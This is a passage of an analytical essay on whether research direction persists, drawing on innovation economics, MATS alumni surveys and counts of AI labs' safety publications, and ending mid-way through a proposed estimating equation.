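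Acemoglu and colleagues also use an economic model to estimate how long the gas boom's damage to green innovation lasts. In the model, scientists choose between green and fossil-fuel research according to expected profit, and each invention improves on the previous one in the same field. A drop in green inventions therefore makes green energy less competitive later, which gives scientists less reason to work on it. Under American policies from 2006 to 2020, the model predicts that the gas boom permanently keeps the country on fossil fuels. If the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy subsidies are permanent, the country switches to clean energy, but green innovation is still lower for decades than it would have been without the boom.

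The model reproduces the patent ratios before and after the boom quite well, although Acemoglu and colleagues didn't tune it to match them. But this match tests only the immediate response to cheaper gas. The model predicts decades of lost green innovation because it assumes that inventions build on earlier ones in the same field, which is the question here.

### Why some pushes lasted

Patenting in the wartime fields eventually grew rapidly, while the energy boom mostly reversed. Neither the size nor the duration of the push explains the difference. The American government spent more on energy research in 1979 alone than the OSRD spent during the whole war, and energy budgets grew for about seven years, whereas the wartime programme lasted about five.

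Demand after the push is a better candidate. After the war, electronics grew into a large industry with buyers for better products. Grubb and colleagues point out that a new source of electricity provides the same product as the old ones, so it has to compete on cost. New energy sources usually couldn't do that once oil became cheap again. The shale boom and the car study also fit this account. In the car study, higher fuel prices kept clean research profitable for as long as they lasted.

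New entrants may also have mattered. The radar counties gained new laboratories and inventors, who could carry on the work even if the original contractors lost interest. The Spanish simulation instead follows a fixed group of firms that drop out one at a time, and the effect disappears.

But some of the contrast may come from the methods. Gross and Sampat compared funded counties with others over decades. Someone looking only at Middlesex County's patent totals in the first years after the war would have concluded that the push had failed. Nobody has made a similar comparison for energy technologies, so a modest lasting effect of the 1970s money could have gone unnoticed.

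Clustering and continued funding can explain the wartime case, and current budgets and demand can explain most of the energy case. The Spanish and Italian studies come closest to showing that a firm's own past changes what it does later, but they measure whether and how much a firm innovates, so they provide little evidence on how it chooses between two kinds of research. None of these studies tracks individual scientists. When the wartime contracts ended, the radar researchers could have stayed where they were, moved to a new company nearby, or returned to their earlier work, and patent counts by county would not distinguish these cases.

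## Does persistence lie with the researchers or with the firm?

Every equation so far measures past work by firm. But the researchers who write a lab's safety papers can leave, and labs sometimes close their safety teams. If those researchers take what they learned with them, the lab's past work is a poor predictor of its future work.

Suppose a lab has built up a safety stock of 50 by publishing 10 papers a year, and then the whole team resigns. With 20 percent decay, the stock is still 40 a year later. The car study's elasticity of 0.31 then implies that the lab will publish about 9.3 safety papers the following year. But if the stock left with the team, the lab will publish none until it hires replacements. The papers will appear at whichever lab hired the team, and that lab will seem to have changed direction without any past work of its own to explain the change.

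### What happens when people change employer

Economists separate the influence of workers from that of firms by following workers who switch jobs. The table gives an invented example with two labs, X and Y, and three researchers. It shows the share of each researcher's papers that concern safety.

| Researcher | First three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% at X | 80% at X |
| Ben | 20% at Y | 20% at Y |
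| Carla | 60% at X | 40% at Y |

Ana's share of safety research is 60 percentage points higher than Ben's, which could be because X encourages it or because Ana prefers it. We can't tell which from these two researchers alone. Carla worked at both labs, and her share was 20 points lower at Y. If that drop measures the difference between the labs, the labs account for 20 of the 60 points between Ana and Ben, and the other 40 are personal. If Carla's share had been the same at both labs, all 60 points would be personal.

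Written as an equation, this is

share(i,t) = person(i) + lab(i,t) + u(i,t)

where person(i) is whatever researcher i takes from job to job, lab(i,t) is the effect of the lab where i works in year t, and u(i,t) is everything else. John Abowd and colleagues introduced the method in 1999 to study French wages, and found that differences between workers explained more of the variation in pay than differences between employers.

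The method assumes that people don't move because their interests have changed. If Carla had left for Y because she had lost interest in safety, Y would not have caused the drop, but the equation would still attribute it to Y. The example also relies on a single mover. With real data, the estimate for a lab that few people have joined or left can be badly off.

The split between researchers and firm differs from Heckman's. Ana's 40 extra points could come from a conviction that safety matters, which is a lasting preference, or from skills gained on earlier safety projects, which is feedback. Either would follow Ana to a new job. The lab's 20 points could likewise come from its founders' wishes or from tools its safety team built.

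### Inventors and their employers

*Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Cabral, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues, 2020) uses 37 years of American patents. The data cover more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern, the business school where Luís Cabral teaches. It found that inventors' own skills and knowledge were 5 to 10 times as important as the firm's capabilities in explaining why some inventors produce more than others.

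If the same were true of AI labs, most of a safety team's productivity would leave with the team. But the study measures how much people invent, and a lab's research direction depends on what its researchers choose to work on or what their managers assign them.

The closest evidence on that comes from *The role of human capital* (Liu, Mao and Tian, 2023), which studied 204,678 inventors at 5,722 American firms from 1970 to 2003. About 16 percent of the inventors changed employer. Like Cabral's team, Liu and co-authors looked at output, but they also looked at what they call innovation strategy. They called a patent "exploitative" if at least 60 percent of its citations were to knowledge already familiar from the past five years, and "exploratory" if at least 60 percent were to anything else.

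Differences between inventors explained six to eight times as much of the variation in output as differences between firms did. For strategy, the two mattered about equally. Liu and colleagues suggest that firms matter more for strategy than for output because they help decide which ideas to pursue. Inventors come up with ideas, but colleagues and managers review them and drop most.

Two measurement problems bias the results in opposite directions. The average inventor appears in the data for about six years and files 0.9 patents a year, so a run of good luck can easily be mistaken for a personal trait, which exaggerates the inventors' role. The definition of familiar knowledge includes the firm's own recent patents and the patents they cite. A firm with a large portfolio will therefore tend to look exploitative whoever works there, and this exaggerates the firm's role. The finding that inventors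 and firms contribute about equally is only a rough estimate.

Exploring and exploiting are strategies rather than topics, and a battery engineer or an engine designer can do either. Nobody seems to have used job changes to find out whether the firm or the inventor determines the choice between clean and dirty technology, or between safety and capability research. I suspect a firm has at least as much influence over topic as over strategy, because managers approve projects and, at an AI lab, decide who gets computing power.

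Liu and colleagues also studied American states whose courts adopted a doctrine that stops employees who know trade secrets from joining other firms. Once inventors found it harder to leave, the firm's influence on strategy grew relative to theirs, but its influence on output didn't. AI researchers can probably bargain for more say over their research than most of these inventors could, because they have many other employers to choose from, as the moves between OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind suggest.

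Inventors who moved tended to join firms whose strategy differed from their own, but to work there with people whose strategy was similar. Similarly, a small but good safety team might attract a safety researcher to an AI lab that does mostly capability research. The researcher's direction wouldn't change, and the lab's would change only slightly.

### How much it costs a researcher to change subject

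People who change firms will take their research direction with them only if they tend to stick to it. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, found that researchers are cited less when they move away from their earlier work. The 2024 version covers 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.8 million patents, and *Nature* published the study in 2025.

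To measure how far a new paper is from its author's earlier work, they compared the journals it cites with those the author cited in the previous three years. The measure, which they call the pivot size, is

pivot = 1 − (R_new · R_past) / (|R_new| × |R_past|)

R_past lists how often the author previously cited each journal, and R_new lists how often the new paper cites each one. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

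Suppose an author has cited journal P 30 times and journal Q 40 times. A new paper that cites P 3 times and Q 4 times has a pivot of 0, because the proportions are the same. A paper that cites Q 3 times and a new journal, R, 4 times has a pivot of 1 − (40 × 3) / (5 × 50), which is 0.52. If the paper cites only journals the author has never cited, the pivot is 1. For patents, which rarely cite journals, Hill and co-authors instead used the technology codes of the patents cited.

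A paper counted as a hit if it was among the top 5 percent most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for papers with the largest pivots. For patents, the figures were 8.0 and 3.8 percent.

Weaker researchers might change subject more often, so Hill and colleagues also compared each paper with the same researcher's other papers. Papers with the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the researcher's other work, and those with the largest pivots were 1.8 points less likely. This gap of about 3.9 points is three-quarters of the gap across all papers, so most of the penalty for pivoting isn't due to differences between researchers.

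The penalty held in 93 percent of the scientific fields and has grown over the past five decades. It also applied to young researchers, who have little reputation to lose. Hill and co-authors checked whether the penalty arises because a pivoting author has to win over a new audience. When they compared papers by the same author in the same journal, the penalty was 28 percent smaller, so reputation probably explains some of it but not most. They think the main cause is a lack of expertise. High-pivot papers tend to combine knowledge in unusual ways but lack a deep grounding in the combinations that already work.

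This is a plausible form of feedback within an individual researcher. After three years of safety research, a researcher's next safety paper is likely to do better than a paper on an unfamiliar topic, which gives them a reason to continue. But the penalty for switching topics doesn't stop people from doing it. Outside Covid-19 research, the median paper in 2020 had a pivot of 0.60, so researchers change their reading a lot even in ordinary times.

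The Covid-19 pandemic was a strong outside pull that changed what many scientists worked on within months. Papers on the disease had a median pivot of 0.82, and scientists switched despite the usual penalty to their papers. This is little evidence of whether they kept working on Covid-19 after attention moved on, which a funder hoping for lasting change would want to know.

The distance between safety and capability research is probably small on this measure, because papers of both kinds cite many of the same machine learning conferences. Someone who trains language models to write better code could switch to training them to refuse dangerous requests and still use most of the same literature. The move to interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, is larger. If the penalty depends on distance, it should only weakly discourage many AI researchers from changing direction.

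### Objections to the pivot penalty

The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public reviews of research, commissioned one evaluation of the study, which Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarise in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the result but thought the study should have explored the benefits of pivoting more. They also suggested other explanations for the lower citations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. Hill and co-authors don't appear to have published a reply.

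The 2024 version of the paper already partly answers several of these points. The penalty remained with distance measured by field, with citations counted over shorter or longer periods, and in comparisons of one person's papers in the same journal at around the same time. It also appeared in outcomes other than scientists' citations. Patents were 43 percent less likely to cite the highest-pivot papers than the lowest-pivot ones, and the highest-pivot patents were worth 29 percent less, as estimated from companies' share prices.

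The objection about benefits is harder to answer. Hill and colleagues checked whether large pivots occasionally succeed spectacularly, and found that they are even scarcer among the top 0.1 percent of papers. But a paper can be useful without being cited much. If few people work on a safety problem, a newcomer's mediocre paper on it may do more good than the same person's excellent paper on a crowded one. The penalty measures what the researcher loses by moving, which is what matters for persistence.

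### The cost appears before there is a career

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that doctoral applicants who try to change discipline are already at a disadvantage, even though they have had little time to build up expertise or contacts. The study concludes that losing expertise and contacts built up over a career can't fully explain the penalty for switching. Those who get in are less likely to graduate, and no more likely than others to produce exceptional work.

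A letter of recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. This evidence is suggestive, according to the study, and applicants who can get such a letter may be better prepared in other ways. But it suggests that persistence can also come from the people who control entry to a field, rather than from the researcher or the employer. They prefer applicants who already have a connection to the field, so a newcomer's first contact with it can have a lasting effect.

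### Can money move scientists to a new topic?

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists study. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sometimes invites proposals on a topic it chooses. Myers studied which scientists responded to these calls, given how close the topic was to their own work and how much money was offered.

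Getting scientists to change topic even slightly took a substantial amount of money. Scientists' decisions to apply depended on both the money and the similarity to their past work, but similarity mattered much more, according to an American Economic Association note on the study. The calls attracted more productive scientists, and Myers thinks this may more than offset the extra cost.

The difficulty of changing research topics has two opposite implications for a temporary push. A scientist who has moved into a new topic would find it hard to leave, so the change might last after the grant ends. But a call for proposals will mostly attract people whose work was already close to the topic. A funder could then see plenty of good safety research from its grant holders and conclude that it had changed their direction, when many of them would have moved toward safety anyway.

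### Energy inventors rarely switch

The car study found that firms respond to fuel prices, but it didn't follow individual engineers. Dugoua and Gerarden (2025), in *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, followed individual inventors in electricity, using changes in natural gas prices to see how they responded when clean technology became more profitable.

Economic models of clean innovation often assume that scientists can quickly move from dirty to clean research. Dugoua and Gerarden pointed out in slides for a 2023 conference that training in a field takes years. Their working paper from the same year supports this point: very few of the inventors in their data held patents in both clean and dirty energy.

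They estimate that if the price of gas rose enough to reflect the damage from its carbon emissions, clean patenting would increase by about a third in the medium run. Most of the increase would come from inventors already working on clean technology, who would file more patents. New inventors would account for a smaller share of the increase than their usual share of clean patents.

So an industry can change direction even if hardly anyone in it does. The old engine makers that moved into electric vehicles may have done so by expanding their small electric teams and hiring chemists, rather than by teaching their engine designers to make batteries. In that case, individual engineers were much more persistent than their employers, and the firm's estimated feedback of 0.31 depends partly on how quickly it can replace one kind of specialist with another.

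AI labs can probably redeploy people more easily than this, because many of their researchers can do both kinds of work. But the energy result suggests that a sudden increase in safety funding would at first go mostly to existing safety researchers, and that their number would limit how much extra work the money could buy.

### Do people who train in AI safety stay in it?

Training programmes for new safety researchers offer some direct evidence on AI. The best documented is MATS, which pairs fellows with established researchers for about twelve weeks. Fellows come from universities and ordinary technology jobs and go on to work for many different employers, so if they stay in the field, a single employer's preferences can't be the reason.

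In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 78 percent were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and 68 percent had published alignment research since joining. Only one reported working on AI capabilities, though two others who reported such work answered too late to be included in the statistics.

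Those three show how blurred the categories are. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Another, also at Anthropic, described the job as alignment and pretraining. The third was helping to start companies that improve AI safety. The only clear move into capability research was at a lab that people join partly for its reputation for safety.

Only 46 percent of the estimated 157 former fellows answered. If everyone who didn't answer had left alignment research, the share still in it would be about 36 percent. If they had all stayed, it would be about 90 percent. People who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in its surveys, so the true share is likely to be below the 78 percent found among respondents, though the data don't show by how much.

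More recent figures look similar. MATS says it has trained 446 fellows and that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. According to another MATS announcement, the 80 percent covers only alumni who finished before 2025, not all 446 fellows. It also includes security work, which the 78 percent for alignment research may not.

There is also a survey from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. In its analysis, MATS warns of a strong bias toward engaged alumni. The analysis is also inconsistent: its table puts 83 to 100 percent of each group of respondents at AI safety organisations, while the text says 50 to 80 percent or more. The table also places at least half of every group at a leading AI lab, which means many people must be counted in both columns. We can't tell from the survey how many alumni do safety research at the labs.

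All of these figures also reflect whom MATS admits. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that applicants were asked which safety courses and organisations they had been involved with and for how long, and were scored on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference list. Most people chosen this way would still be in the field two years later even if the programme had taught them nothing.

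MATS has asked fellows what they would have done without the programme. In the winter of 2023–24, 24 percent of the 63 fellows said they might have done alignment research on their own, without a mentor, and 21 percent said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. Fellows could choose more than one answer, so the two groups may overlap. The answers suggest that the programme sped up some careers that had already begun and changed the direction of others.

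The former fellows believe MATS made a difference. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it, though "possibly" can mean a wide range of likelihoods. In the 2025 survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The last three benefits would help someone get a first job in safety even if the programme had taught them little, much as a letter from inside the field helped the doctoral applicants.

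I think these surveys make it likely that people who enter AI safety research tend to stay for at least a year or two and keep that interest when they change employers. It is unclear how much of this is due to training and how much to prior conviction. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to separate the two, as the Italian study did with start-ups.

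## What do public records show about safety research at AI labs?

The MATS surveys track people from job to job, but finding out whether a lab keeps doing safety research requires counting what the lab produces. Several researchers have tried this. They count different kinds of publications and define safety differently, and their results differ even on which lab publishes the most.

### Blog posts

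*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts titles from OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, Anthropic's blog from 2021 to 2025, and DeepMind's index of papers, which begins in 2023. Google's language model Gemini classified the titles, and a title counted as safety if Gemini assigned that label a probability of at least 50%. Safety's share of titles fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI, and rose slightly at DeepMind.

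The counts are small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so classifying one post differently would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The margins of error for the three labs overlap or nearly overlap. DeepMind's figure isn't really comparable with the other two, because a list of papers includes work that a company would not feature on its blog.

After the count appeared, a reader pointed out that it had missed a separate blog where Anthropic's alignment researchers post much of their work. The reader gave 15 examples, including a report on a joint evaluation exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's main page carried 30 posts in a year, 9 of them about safety, and the alignment blog carried 15 more safety posts, the safety share would be 30 percent on the main page but 53 percent across both. If the missing posts are mostly recent,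 they could account for much of Anthropic's apparent decline.

Another reader objected that the labs publish little of their capability research on language models, while DeepMind can safely publish its work in the natural sciences. DeepMind therefore looks less focused on safety than a lab that publishes only safety papers. The most important measure is the share of a lab's work on its leading models that concerns safety, and the reader thought public data couldn't show this. That seems right for the size of the share, but a change in the published share could still be informative, though only if the lab's publishing habits stayed the same.

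### Conference papers

A much larger count from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 on. A language model sorted the papers into AI safety, reliability, ethics and general capabilities based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
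| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety's share grew about 25-fold in seven years, and nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 alone.

Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of these safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is about a tenth of the papers, or less if some have authors from more than one lab. Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no link to an established safety organisation. The search probably missed about 10 percent of affiliations.

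The lab totals depend heavily on the rule for crediting joint papers. Counting only papers that its own researchers led reduces DeepMind's total from 107 to 42, which is fewer than the 48 that MATS led. The totals also combine all eight years, so they don't show whether any lab's output rose or fell.

A count of conference papers misses reports, blog posts and papers that researchers never submitted. It probably undercounts Anthropic's research more than DeepMind's, since Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own sites.

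The conference trend seems reliable. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, close to the table's 6.1 percent for 2025. But the two counts share many papers and both used DeepSeek language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be.

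The measured level of safety research depends heavily on what counts as safety. Silva included research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, but not general work on making models reliable. Roytburg and Miller had earlier sorted many of the same papers using a broader definition. Of the 1,882 papers they called safety, Silva's classification put only 27 percent in safety and almost two-thirds in reliability or general machine learning. An economist measuring a lab's stock of safety research would first have to choose between these definitions.

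### The changing mix of topics

As the number of safety papers grew, their topics changed substantially. Silva found that 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, mostly through interpretability, compared with 33 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the combined share of papers on attacking models to find weaknesses, defending them, removing unwanted abilities and testing for threats rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the abstract theory of how an ideal decision-maker would behave, fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent.

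These shares exaggerate some of the declines, because there were only 34 safety papers in 2020. Agent foundations went from about 6 papers to about 8, and interpretability grew from about 19 to more than 400. Their shares fell because newcomers mostly chose other subjects.

Most of the people who wrote the 2025 papers didn't write the 2020 ones, so this comparison doesn't test whether individuals or labs stick with their topics. It does suggest that an early start does little to help a topic keep its share of a fast-growing field. Interpretability had the largest body of past work in 2020 and still lost share to research prompted by the arrival of chatbots, much as cheap gas outweighed green inventors' accumulated knowledge.

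An equation that treats all past safety research as a single stock may find weak feedback even if each topic sustains itself. For example, a lab that spent 2021 on interpretability has tools and experience that may be of little use for testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Silva counted only 28 papers in six years on four topics that people often associate with catastrophic risk: deception, dangerous abilities, biological weapons and keeping control of untrustworthy models. That leaves almost no data for analysing each topic separately.

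### Counts for each lab and year

The most useful data series for studying labs is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which independent experts grade nine AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it. The index lists research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. It leaves out capability research and papers about models stating falsehoods.

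| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic published the most safety papers by this count but came last of the three big labs in the conference count. By the institute's figures, Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while in the blog count safety's share of its posts fell. Both can be true if Anthropic's other output grew even faster. For a study of research direction, the share matters more than the number, but calculating it requires counting capability research, which labs tend to withhold.

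Some of the changes in the table are too small to interpret. If a lab's papers arrived at random at a constant average rate of 11 a year, the yearly count would typically differ from 11 by about 3. DeepMind's counts of 13, 11 and 9 are within that range, and its pace in early 2026 would give 17 papers over a full year. OpenAI's jump from 2 to 12 is harder to attribute to chance, as is Anthropic's growth.

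DeepMind published almost twice as many safety papers as Anthropic in 2023, but fewer than half as many in 2025. At the end of 2024, DeepMind still had the larger safety stock, about 21 to Anthropic's 17, assuming the car study's 20 percent decay rate and ignoring anything before 2023. The larger stock evidently didn't determine which lab published more in 2025. Comparing two labs can't rule out feedback, though, because Anthropic may have had other reasons to expand, such as faster growth of the whole company.

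The most persistent pattern in the table is that four companies have no papers in any year, which could reflect a lasting lack of interest or the cost of building a team from nothing. But a company with no listed papers may still do safety work. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, told the institute that it had a safety centre with more than ten technical staff. The centre works on problems such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions, but the list counts research on everyday product safety only if it bears on extreme risks.

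Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025. The institute then added newer papers and the entries for the last five companies in the table. The two compilers may judge borderline papers differently, so a change between early 2025 and 2026 could come from the switch in compilers.

Broader definitions give much larger numbers. Strauss and colleagues, who also counted research on bias, privacy and policy, examined 2,540 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with an author at Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. They classified 383 of them, or 15 percent, as safety and reliability papers, compared with 12 percent at six leading American universities. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Access* published a version with the same totals in 2026.

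One count divides the credit for joint papers, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Google and DeepMind together produced 969 generative AI papers of all kinds, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Google and DeepMind have published far more than Anthropic, or at least more in places that databases cover, but they don't do 15 times as much research.

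Delaney's mapping is the earliest detailed count for the three big labs. It includes 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, an average of about ten per lab per year. It covers only technical research on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, so it is narrower than the count by Strauss and colleagues.

### What happens to the teams

Paper counts can stay level even when the researchers who wrote the papers leave. OpenAI has reorganised its safety research repeatedly. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, after both team leaders resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team. Yet OpenAI had 12 papers in 2024, its highest annual count in the institute's table. Papers often come out months after researchers finish the work,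 so people who had already left probably wrote some of those 12.

A similar change happened in 2026. In the spring, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Johannes Heidecke led its work on safety systems and listed Preparedness among its safety groups. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that by July, Heidecke was leaving and OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president.

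The Financial Times then reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether its models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the merger strengthened or weakened safety research. Safety researchers may get more influence over how OpenAI trains its models if they report to the same person as everyone else, but they may also lose the one senior manager whose job was to argue for their budget. Either effect would take months to appear in the publication record, and a fall in the number of papers in 2027 could have several other causes.

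In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing several safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. If they are right, the main damage may be that the remaining staff become unwilling to study some questions, which paper counts don't measure.

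Labs can also change direction within safety research without closing anything. In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead seek partial understanding that helps with practical tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden goal. The team cited rapid AI progress and the mixed record of its own field. This is an unusual case of past research affecting later research by showing what didn't work. A prediction based on the number of past papers would have pointed toward more of the same research.

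Some labs have also weakened their safety pledges. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that commitment in 2026 and now promises to delay only under conditions that depend on its competitors. DeepMind first said it "would" put development on hold, then that it might, and then made no such commitment. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Meta weakened their pledges too.

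Anthropic kept publishing many safety papers while it loosened its promises, so a change in a lab's pledges doesn't necessarily mean a change in its research output. Changes in pledges still matter for estimating how past safety research affects future research, because firm fixed effects control for a lab's preference for safety research only if that preference stays constant. If labs revised their main safety commitments within three years, their willingness to fund safety research probably changed too.

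### How selective publication distorts the record

All the counts depend on what labs decide to publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. They cite a news report that DeepMind may be withholding papers so that competitors can't use them. DeepMind took over development of Google's Gemini models in those years, so its researchers may instead have written fewer papers.

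Labs have reasons to withhold some safety research too. A study that finds a serious flaw in a product can hurt sales or attract regulators, but a paper on a technique that makes models more obedient is good publicity and gives away less than a capability paper would. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* cites DeepMind safety researchers who said it had become harder to get permission to publish, though these are informal remarks from people its author knows.

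Publishing a constant share of safety research does little to bias the estimated elasticity. If a lab always publishes half of its safety research, its yearly count and measured stock are both half their true size, but the elasticity between them is the same because it depends only on percentage changes.

A change in what a lab publishes can change safety's share of its papers even if its research stays the same. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects every year. If it publishes everything, safety is 10 percent of its papers. If it then withholds four-fifths of its capability research, it publishes 10 safety papers and 18 others, and safety's share rises to 36 percent. This could explain both OpenAI's rising share and DeepMind's slight rise.

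A change of habit can also create false persistence. Suppose the same lab gets a cautious legal department at the start of year 4, which approves only half of the safety papers:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety projects completed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety papers published | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Years with few papers follow other years with few papers, so a researcher running a regression would conclude that publishing less this year causes the lab to publish less next year. A firm fixed effect doesn't correct for this, because what the lab discloses changed within the period. The problem is the same as with a drifting preference, but here the lab's disclosure drifts.

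Publication delays cause a different error. If a funder pays a lab for 10 extra safety projects in year 1 only, and internal review holds back half of the resulting papers until year 2, the record shows 5 extra papers in each year. The lagged-shock test would estimate feedback of 1, because the effect is as large in the second year as in the first, but the true feedback is zero. OpenAI's 2024 papers may include a similar backlog from the Superalignment team.

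A change in the share of projects a lab publishes can also hide a change in its research. If a lab cuts its safety projects from 20 a year to 10 but starts publishing all of them instead of half, it still publishes 10 papers a year, and an outsider would wrongly conclude that its direction was stable.

Labs can also create such changes by opening a new outlet. OpenAI launched an alignment blog in December 2025 and told the Future of Life Institute that this was part of sharing more of its unfinished research. The number of safety posts across all of OpenAI's sites rises sharply from that month. Some of the increase may be new research, but much of it is probably the kind of work that OpenAI used to keep internal.

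Finally, the classifiers use only titles and abstracts, so their results depend on how authors describe their work. As AI safety became fashionable after 2023, some researchers probably started describing work on reliability or security as safety. Year terms would control for this shift if it affected all labs equally, but not if one lab's publicity team took it further than the others.

### Do the labs' directions look stable?

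The record is short, but whether a company does safety research at all looks very stable, while the amount varies. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI have published safety research in every year of the institute's table, and four companies never have. DeepMind lost its lead within two years, OpenAI went from 2 papers to 12, and the blog counts suggest that safety's share moved in opposite directions at Anthropic and OpenAI.

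The labs' output of safety papers also grew more slowly than the field's. The nine companies in the institute's table published 22 safety papers in 2023 and 41 in 2025, while safety papers at the three big conferences rose from 101 to 744. The two lists define safety differently, so their growth rates can't be compared precisely, but the gap is large. Either the labs were already doing much of their safety research in 2023 and had less room to grow, or they have since published a smaller share of it.

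None of these trends measures whether past safety research affected later research. Anthropic's growth from 7 papers to 20 would be expected if its early research had made later research easier. The same growth would be expected if the founders had always wanted a fifth of the company to work on safety and the company tripled in size, or if the company was competing for customers who care about reliability.

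A steady share would be no more informative, since the hypothetical labs A and B kept their output constant with or without feedback. A falling share would not show that feedback is absent either. If the elasticity were about 0.3, as in the car study, most of a lab's extra output from an early push would disappear within a few years, and a surge in new product work could easily hide the rest.

Estimating path dependence would require comparing what a lab did after an unusual amount of safety research with what it would have done otherwise. None of these counts includes that comparison, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI labs. The closest evidence comes from abrupt changes in the record, such as the end of the Superalignment team, but OpenAI's leadership chose those changes for reasons that probably also affected its later research.

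## How could feedback be estimated with so few AI labs?

A researcher could fit a version of the car study's equation to AI labs using public papers. The main difficulty is that there are only about ten labs, whereas the car study followed 3,412 patent holders. With so few labs, even a careful estimate would be imprecise, and some standard methods would give badly wrong answers.

### The data and the equation

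The simplest unit of observation is one lab in one half-year. The nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* plus Microsoft make ten labs, and 2019 to 2026 covers eight years. For each lab and half-year, the researcher counts safety papers and capability papers, dating each paper by when it first became public.

No single database covers all the labs. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, contained no Anthropic papers, and that their data seemed to lack an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. They added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's. A study of persistence would have to search every lab's output by the same rules in every year, because otherwise a change in coverage would look like a change in research.

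The knowledge stocks work as before, with the 20 percent annual loss converted to 10.6 percent each half-year. AI knowledge may become outdated much faster than car patents, so the researcher should also try 50 percent a year, or 29 percent each half-year. For the older labs, the counts should start several years before 2019, because at 20 percent annual decay a paper from 2015 still has 41 percent of its weight in 2019.

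The equation for safety papers is then:

SAFE(i,t) = exp[ b × ln KS(i,t−1) + c × ln KC(i,t−1) + w × X(i,t−1) + T(t) ] × h(i) + u(i,t)

- SAFE(i,t) is the number of safety papers from lab i in half-year t.
- KS and KC are the lab's stocks of safety and capability papers.
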